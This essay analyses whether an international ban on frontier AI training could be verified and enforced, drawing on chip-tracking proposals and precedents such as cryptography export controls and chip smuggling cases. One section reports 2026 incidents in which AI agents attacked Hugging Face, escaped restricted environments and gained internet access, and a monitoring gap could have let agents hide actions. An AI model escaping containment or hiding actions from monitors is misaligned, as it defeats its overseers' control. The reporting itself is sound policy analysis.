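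How much inspection an agreement needs depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that almost everything has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements fail. They look at how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors can recognise a missile silo in satellite images, so they don't have to go inside. If the two versions look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely, and if the technology is everywhere, close inspection exposes many other secrets. Technologies with both features are the hardest to control.

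AI currently belongs in that group. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and banks, hospitals and armies all use them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison raise similar objections, saying that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz thinks the comparison is still worth making, partly because the differences show which nuclear controls would fail for AI.

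The draft treaty would also require governments to hand over a register of where their AI chips are. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered in a few known places are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. By Coe and Vaynman's argument, a government might refuse for that very reason. To reduce this concern, the draft would allow military and intelligence sites to have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring. Whether that would be enough depends on whether automatic monitoring can rule out the training of a forbidden model without revealing what the chips are being used for.

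### Watching the chips that governments declare

Under the draft, any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. A register would list every chip in these clusters. Governments would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

Inspectors could verify much of a ban with existing methods. Barnett and colleagues graded verification measures by how ready the technology was in mid-2025. They saw no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, monitoring them continuously or confirming that a chip factory had shut down. They gave their lowest grade to monitoring through software and to security features built into chips. Scher and colleagues think reliable versions of these built-in features are two to five years away.

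Until better monitoring technology is available, human inspectors can take its place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal verification methods were not yet feasible, but that physical access to data centres could often replace them. If inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch them off, which an inspector can easily check. However, everyone who was using the chips lawfully then loses access to them. Better monitoring would therefore do more to reduce the disruption to lawful users than to make the ban stricter.

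Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe six largely separate ways to check on large-scale AI work:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

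They think any one of these could eventually be enough, and that using several would guard against one failing. The three that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The three that rely on equipment need much more engineering work, and until that is done a violator could probably evade them.

Some of that work has begun. Thousands of chips training a model together tend to work in step, so training draws power in a different pattern from answering questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect this pattern even when the operator claims only to be running existing models. Over a long training run, the method caught most attempts at concealment within a day. This is the kind of evidence a ban would need under Vaynman and Volpe's argument, because it distinguishes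 two uses of the same chip without reading anyone's data. The method works only on chips that train in step, and only in a building where inspectors have already installed a meter.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit on the connection between a data centre and the outside world and record the traffic for later checking. Both sides could trust it even if neither trusted the other's chips. The design is still schematic.

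All these methods work better for detecting training than for judging what a finished model is doing. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could mostly leave them alone. By September 2026, Amodei had written that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. If he is right, inspectors would also have to watch what models are working on, and Scher and colleagues do not know how difficult that would be.

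### Finding the chips that nobody declares

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, a chip-based ban would fail first in the search for undeclared chips. They expect inspectors to keep control of declared data centres, since inspectors can always cut the power. They also expect governments to be able to track new chips from the factory, because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces nearly all the most advanced processors, and three firms produce the special memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production altogether.

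Satellites can reliably spot a data centre, mainly by its cooling equipment, if it uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. The draft treaty's limit is 16 H100s, more than 600 times smaller. The table illustrates this gap, assuming as the draft does that a chip runs at half its top speed, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100.

| H100s in one cluster | Time to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations | How hard the cluster is to find, according to the draft's authors |
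| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

A cluster of 1,000 chips might escape notice and could exceed the treaty's limit on training computation in under two weeks. The limit is deliberately low, so exceeding it would not necessarily produce a dangerous system. If a dangerous system took 1,000 times as much computation as the limit allows, the same cluster would need 32 years to train it, and a cluster large enough to do so in a few months would be visible from space. This margin protects the ban, but if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a margin of 1,000 would disappear in a little over six years.

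Governments can also look for chips using sales records, building permits and informers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI used public sources to find the buildings that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, although it looked only for large buildings. It could trace 15.7 million chips to particular companies. Most of the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Police and tax authorities could certainly do better than Epoch in their own countries, but they would be less help to foreign governments if their own state were hiding the chips.

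Once every new chip goes into a declared facility, inspectors have to find only the chips made before the treaty began, and those wear out or become obsolete. Each year without a treaty adds to the number they would have to find.

### Whether anyone could check research

The draft treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, methods for training a model across many unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. Work on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease, would stay lawful. An international body would decide which restricted projects could go ahead under supervision and which would be banned.

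This is the hardest part of the ban to verify. Scher cites an analysis of the new techniques behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those techniques using less computing power than eight H100s provide. The smallest cluster the draft treaty would monitor is twice that size, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

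Small experiments alone are not enough to advance the field, though. Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so researchers have to test them at a larger scale, which is easier to detect. The people who can do this work are also scarce, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, and most would rather keep a legal job. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Progress would probably fall less than effort, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas.

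Scher lists 28 possible measures for checking on research or making violations less likely. Some already exist in other fields. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power station since 1978. The country's financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. Other measures are new, such as having an AI read a company's code and report only signs of forbidden work. This could let the company keep its secrets, but inspectors would need to be sure that the AI had read everything and that nobody had fooled it. Scher also includes lie detectors, despite the lack of good evidence that they work.

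Informers are probably the best hope of exposing a secret government project. In the Soviet programme, Pasechnik's defection was valuable, but it came only after Biopreparat had employed thousands of people for about 15 years. The draft treaty offers informers and their families asylum to encourage earlier reports, but even a delay of two or three years might be too long if a single violation would defeat the ban.

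The problem gets harder if AI systems take over much of the research. A government can count and interview human experts, but it cannot easily do the same with software that anyone can copy and whose smaller versions run on a home computer. Scher thinks people would object less to close surveillance of an AI than of a scientist, but this advantage applies only to systems whose owners have declared them.

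### Accusations and countries outside the treaty

The draft borrows challenge inspections from the chemical convention but weakens them by requiring its executive council to approve each one unanimously. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the chemical convention, an accused government would need three-quarters of the council to vote to stop an inspection. The two countries most able to build superintelligence would therefore have to rely on their own spies to watch each other, which the draft encourages.

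Other countries would have no veto, and some may resent that. Hatz recounts how the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join anyway. Members could own large clusters of AI chips under supervision, and would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

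If a country tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The draft allows such attacks only on credible evidence, which would be hardest to get about a country that had never declared its chips or admitted inspectors.

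## Whether a ban on advanced AI could withstand the demand for it

A ban that inspectors could verify might still collapse if enough companies, customers and armies wanted the technology. Four government restrictions on computing are closer to a ban on AI than the bans on alcohol and nerve gas are: American export controls on cryptography, China's ban on bitcoin mining, American export controls on AI chips, and Italy's temporary block of ChatGPT.

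### American controls on cryptography

From the 1950s American law treated encryption as a munition, so exporting a way to scramble messages so that only the intended reader could understand them required the same kind of licence as exporting tanks. This caused little trouble while the main users were armies and spies, but by the 1970s banks needed encryption to protect transfers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key, and other researchers soon turned the idea into a practical system. When shops began to sell over the internet in the 1990s, almost every business had a use for encryption.

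The government still made companies weaken the software they sold abroad. It commonly limited keys to 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Each extra bit doubles that number, so there are 2⁸⁸ times as many possible 128-bit keys, which Americans could use at home. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break a 40-bit key from the Netscape web browser in about eight days. Foreign customers had good reason to buy from someone else, and American companies complained that the rules were costing them sales.

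The controls were also hard to enforce, because software costs nothing to copy. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Campaigners printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts to make the rules look absurd. In 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would have given phones strong encryption with a way in for the police. Companies and civil liberties groups objected, and the government abandoned it.

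Courts then began to side with the programmers. In 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals court in Ohio reached a similar conclusion in 2000. By then the government had removed most restrictions on retail and open-source encryption.

Export controls on strong encryption lasted for decades and probably delayed its spread, since companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product. The controls also caused harm after they ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

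A trained AI model is also a file, and once its developer publishes it, no government can recall every copy. But a ban on training takes effect before the file exists, and training a frontier model needs physical equipment, which can't be downloaded. The cryptography case is a closer precedent for the restrictions on research that Yudkowsky and Soares want, because new training methods spread as papers and code. American courts might protect those as speech too, though the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

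### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve puzzles, and the winners earn new coins. The work uses so much electricity that large mines resemble data centres. China was the centre of the industry until 2021, when the government banned mining and trading, citing financial stability and energy use. Researchers estimate each country's share of mining from its hash rate, the number of guesses its machines make per second.

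| Date | China's share of world mining | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2019 | About 75% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| April 2021, just before the ban | 46% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| August 2021, just after it | Virtually zero | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |

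China's ban on Bitcoin mining at first appeared completely successful, and Mathis (2021), in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world’s #1 Bitcoin miner*, reported that it had effectively eliminated mining there. Most of the machines had moved to other countries. Between April and August 2021, the American share of global hash power rose from 16.8 to 35.4 per cent and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent, according to Blockworks' *China’s Global Bitcoin Hash Power Slips to 0%, Here’s Why*.

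By January 2022 China was again the second-largest Bitcoin producer, as Forkast's *China banned Bitcoin mining and became world’s No.2 Bitcoin miner* pointed out. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes this to a sudden increase in covert operations. Building that much new capacity in secret within a few months would have been difficult, so some miners had probably never stopped, only hidden their location. If so, the figure of zero was wrong, and the ban never worked as well as it seemed.

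LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* puts China's latest share of worldwide bitcoin mining at 14 per cent, and explains that miners are using cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in some provinces. Because the network is several times larger than it was in 2021, that share probably represents more computing than the whole Chinese industry did just before the ban, although newer machines need less electricity for the same work.

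China's attempt to ban cryptocurrency mining is discouraging for anyone who expects large computing sites to be easy to close, because China has a powerful central government and a state-owned electricity grid, and mining has no military value that might have tempted officials to make exceptions. However, miners can divide their work more easily than AI developers can. Each mining machine makes its guesses independently, so an owner can spread machines across many small buildings with ordinary internet connections. The chips that train a large model must exchange data constantly, so it is hard to scatter them without slowing the work. China also acted alone, so miners could move their machines to a country that welcomed them. A treaty covering every likely host would remove that option.

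### Export controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. President Trump has kept the ban on the most powerful ones, but in 2025 his administration began allowing sales of weaker chips in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds, according to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). That gives the government a financial interest in the trade it restricts, much as liquor taxes once gave it an interest in the sale of alcohol.

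Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A range that wide leaves it unclear whether the authorities catch most of the smuggling or very little.

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The largest case is against a senior vice-president of Super Micro Computer, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and two associates. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers on the men's instructions, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. The FBI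 says the men forged documents and set out fake equipment to deceive auditors. The executive has pleaded not guilty.

In October 2026 prosecutors charged a Californian computer dealer, Greg Lui, with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million through Malaysia and Singapore. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million. If all the servers were bought at that price and each held eight H100 chips, the usual number, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips. Connected in one place, these could exceed the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in about 33 hours. One dealer could therefore have supplied enough chips for a serious violation of that treaty, though not necessarily enough for a dangerous system.

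The authorities have also been slow. Lui's alleged shipments began in 2023. The Commerce Department started investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, in 2024, and inspected its premises in June 2025. In November 2026 the government announced a criminal investigation but no charges. Such delays may be acceptable when the aim is to keep a rival a year or two behind, but they would be much more serious under a ban that a single completed project could defeat.

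Some of the gaps are in the rules themselves. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States that obtained advanced chips. Some of them then leased or sold the chips to firms in Southeast Asia. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, the Commerce Department has since said it will require licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, but will exempt companies based in the United States.

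It is also unclear how hard Nvidia has tried to stop the trade. In November 2026, 15 security and AI policy specialists sent the Justice Department a letter asking it to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence of smuggling (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). A lobbying group that favours AI regulation organised the letter, and the specialists did not claim to have proved anything. Nvidia says that it works closely with the authorities and gives no service or support to smuggled systems.

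The chip controls are in some ways harder to enforce than a treaty would be, because China opposes them and American investigators get no help where the chips end up. A joint ban would require both governments to register their chips and admit inspectors. Smugglers can also pose as ordinary customers now, because most buyers outside China can obtain chips legally. If every sale went to a declared site, a missing server would be easier to notice. But the fake equipment in the Super Micro case suggests that inspectors would have to test the servers as well as count them.

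### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy was the first Western country to block ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the regulator's reasons: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, gave out inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages.

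OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. The regulator then agreed to suspend its order if the company met a list of demands by 30 April, according to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*. The service returned on 28 April, according to The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023). The block was thus a short moratorium with conditions that OpenAI could meet within weeks. The regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

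In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Monash University economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used Italy's block on ChatGPT to measure how much programmers relied on it. They compared activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and in neighbouring countries that still had access. They reported that Italian programmers released about 50 per cent less software in the first two working days of the block. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and it soon disappeared.

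People still quote that figure, but the economists replaced the paper a year later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 programmers instead of about 8,000 and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their output during the ban's first four working days. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days, possibly because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. Programmers as a whole resolved fewer reported problems, which is an important part of routine maintenance.

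*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for longer, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 per cent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. The difference from Kreitmeir and Raschky's result may be due to the longer period, since four days is a short time in a software project. The two studies also used different comparison countries and measures of output. Together they suggest that losing ChatGPT hindered programmers in 2023, but that they could manage without it.

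Many people tried to get round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, rose by 52 points on Google's index on the first working day and averaged about 21 points above the expected level over the week. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website, rose by about 9 per cent, while ordinary use of Tor hardly changed. The searches show only that people were looking for a way in, and nobody has direct figures for how many succeeded.

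A ban on all AI would have been harder on programmers than Italy's block on ChatGPT, which left other tools available, including GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for writing code. The models of 2023 were also much weaker than today's. Italians who evaded the block only had to reach an existing service running on American computers, and doing so would not help anyone build a new frontier model. The block does suggest that a government can control a hosted service by pressuring its owner, since ChatGPT users never had a copy of the model to keep.

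| Restriction | What it controlled | Result | Main difference from a treaty banning frontier training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptography, 1950s to 2000 | Copyable software | Lasted decades, then largely abandoned | The software already existed and anyone could run it |
| Bitcoin mining in China, from 2021 | Hardware, often at large sites | Collapse, then a partial recovery in secret | One country acted alone, and miners could work in small units |
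| AI chips, from 2022 | Hardware | In force, with large-scale smuggling | The country receiving the chips opposes the controls |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Software on its owner's computers | The owner complied, while users looked for ways round | It lasted four weeks and concerned an existing product |

### Who wants AI, and which AI they want

Demand for AI is already enormous. OpenAI counted about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. At $30,000 each, about the price of an H100, the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips would have cost their owners about $600 billion. Chip prices vary widely, so the real total could be well above or below that, but it is certainly in the hundreds of billions. Nvidia left China out of its sales forecast in early 2026, according to AP's report on the Super Micro case, so the company can evidently find enough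 buyers without one of the world's largest markets.

Armies want AI too. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The specialists who wrote to the Justice Department in November feared that smuggled chips would strengthen China's military. If officers come to regard AI as decisive, a ban would have to withstand military demand that the ban on gas mostly avoided.

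However, most of these users want systems that already exist. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter or correct a program would lose nothing on the first day of a ban on superintelligence. Bonabi and colleagues measured the benefits of ChatGPT as it was in early 2023, and most proposals would still allow that version and every later model released before the ban. Counts of users therefore greatly exaggerate how many people would break a ban to get a better system.

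The demand for more capable models comes from a much smaller group, mainly AI companies, their investors and governments. Investors have paid for data centres partly because they expect future models to earn far more than present ones. If a ban removed that prospect, the value of some companies could fall sharply, and their owners would have the money and the motive to lobby against the ban. But existing models need chips to run, so chip makers and data centre owners would keep much of their business, which might soften their opposition.

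The two kinds of demand cannot be completely separated. Customers tend to switch to a better model when one appears, and a company that cannot offer it loses them. People may also come to expect regular improvements, and would then notice a ban after a year or two even if they lost nothing at the start. A country outside the ban that kept improving its models would make the loss much more obvious. Delaying a ban also adds to the products people would expect to keep, because more models would be released before it took effect.

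Polls suggest that much of the public would accept restrictions. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. But the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on the issue, found that year that 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

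People can give these answers and still use chatbots heavily, because they can like current models and fear much stronger ones. But the answers are a poor guide to how long support would last. Support for a ban on superintelligence might weaken, as support for Prohibition did, if the ban made existing services slower or more expensive, or if people came to believe it was denying them a cure for a disease. A poll also does not measure how much people care. A voter who mildly prefers caution may do nothing about it, while a company with billions of dollars at stake can pay lobbyists for years.

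### The pauses of 2026

The companies that most want better models stopped some of their own work in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or reach the internet. It then suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

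During the two weeks, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. Staff were to stop any activity that set off a serious alarm unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI admitted that the security work had caused significant costs and delays.

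In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models. As a test, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. The pause began on 20 September and lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

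OpenAI described the repairs on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, said they had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

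Anthropic delayed its next model for similar reasons and for longer, at least six weeks.

These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can halt frontier training at short notice and resume it without wrecking its business. They also show that a frightening incident can lead to action within weeks, before any law requires it. A voluntary pause is in one respect harder than a compulsory one, because the company's rivals need not stop.

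The pauses are much weaker evidence about a ban that lasts for years. A laboratory whose agents escape has its own reasons to stop, since it could face lawsuits or lose control of its systems. The pauses also served the companies' plans, because safer research environments allowed them to continue, whereas a lasting ban would end those plans. OpenAI kept doing smaller training runs and evaluations during its summer pause, and it decided for itself when conditions were good enough to restart. Nobody has seen how a company would behave if a regulator ordered it to stay closed after its own staff had concluded that the work was safe.

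A long ban would also be harder to sustain than a short pause, such as the one on recombinant-DNA research in 1974. A company that falls 11 days behind its competitors can probably make up the time, and its investors may hardly notice. During a ten-year ban, its best researchers would leave, its chips would become obsolete and its investors would want their money back. Some of those researchers might take their knowledge to a country outside the ban.

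### What governments are willing to do

A ban most needs the support of the American government, but President Trump has refused to slow AI development. His administration's main restriction, the control on chips, is meant to keep the United States ahead rather than to stop AI development. In their November statement on smuggling, the Commerce and Justice departments described semiconductors as among the country's most valuable strategic assets and promised to protect its technological advantage. The officials who now license exports and inspect foreign data centres for that purpose could also be useful to a treaty.

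The White House accord on AI is voluntary, so a company can stop following it without breaking the law. The accord might still get companies used to outside scrutiny, and a later government could turn some of its promises into legal duties. But a voluntary accord is weakest when a company most wants to keep developing advanced AI, which is when a ban would matter. A company that expected a rival to leave the accord would also have reason to leave first.

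The incoming Democratic Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto by President Trump, and many of those who want an AI law do not want a ban. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so an American ban before then probably requires him to change his mind. A serious accident might persuade him, though the attack on Hugging Face did not. The British government has also rejected a ban, and Britain alone could not stop American or Chinese companies.

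The United States and China have also begun a dialogue on AI. Such talks can lead to real limits, but they take time. The American and Soviet governments took two and a half years of formal negotiations, from November 1969 to May 1972, to sign their first agreements on strategic weapons. Both already had large arsenals, and each could count much of the other's by satellite. AI negotiators would have to agree on what to count while the technology was changing.

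A freeze on frontier AI would preserve the leading country's lead, so Chinese officials might see an American proposal for one as an extension of the chip export controls, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve the American nuclear monopoly. They would have more reason to accept if they expected to fall further behind without a freeze, or if they thought that neither side could control the result of the race. American negotiators could offer to relax the chip controls for declared and inspected data centres, but the officials now prosecuting smugglers would probably regard that as giving away the country's main advantage.
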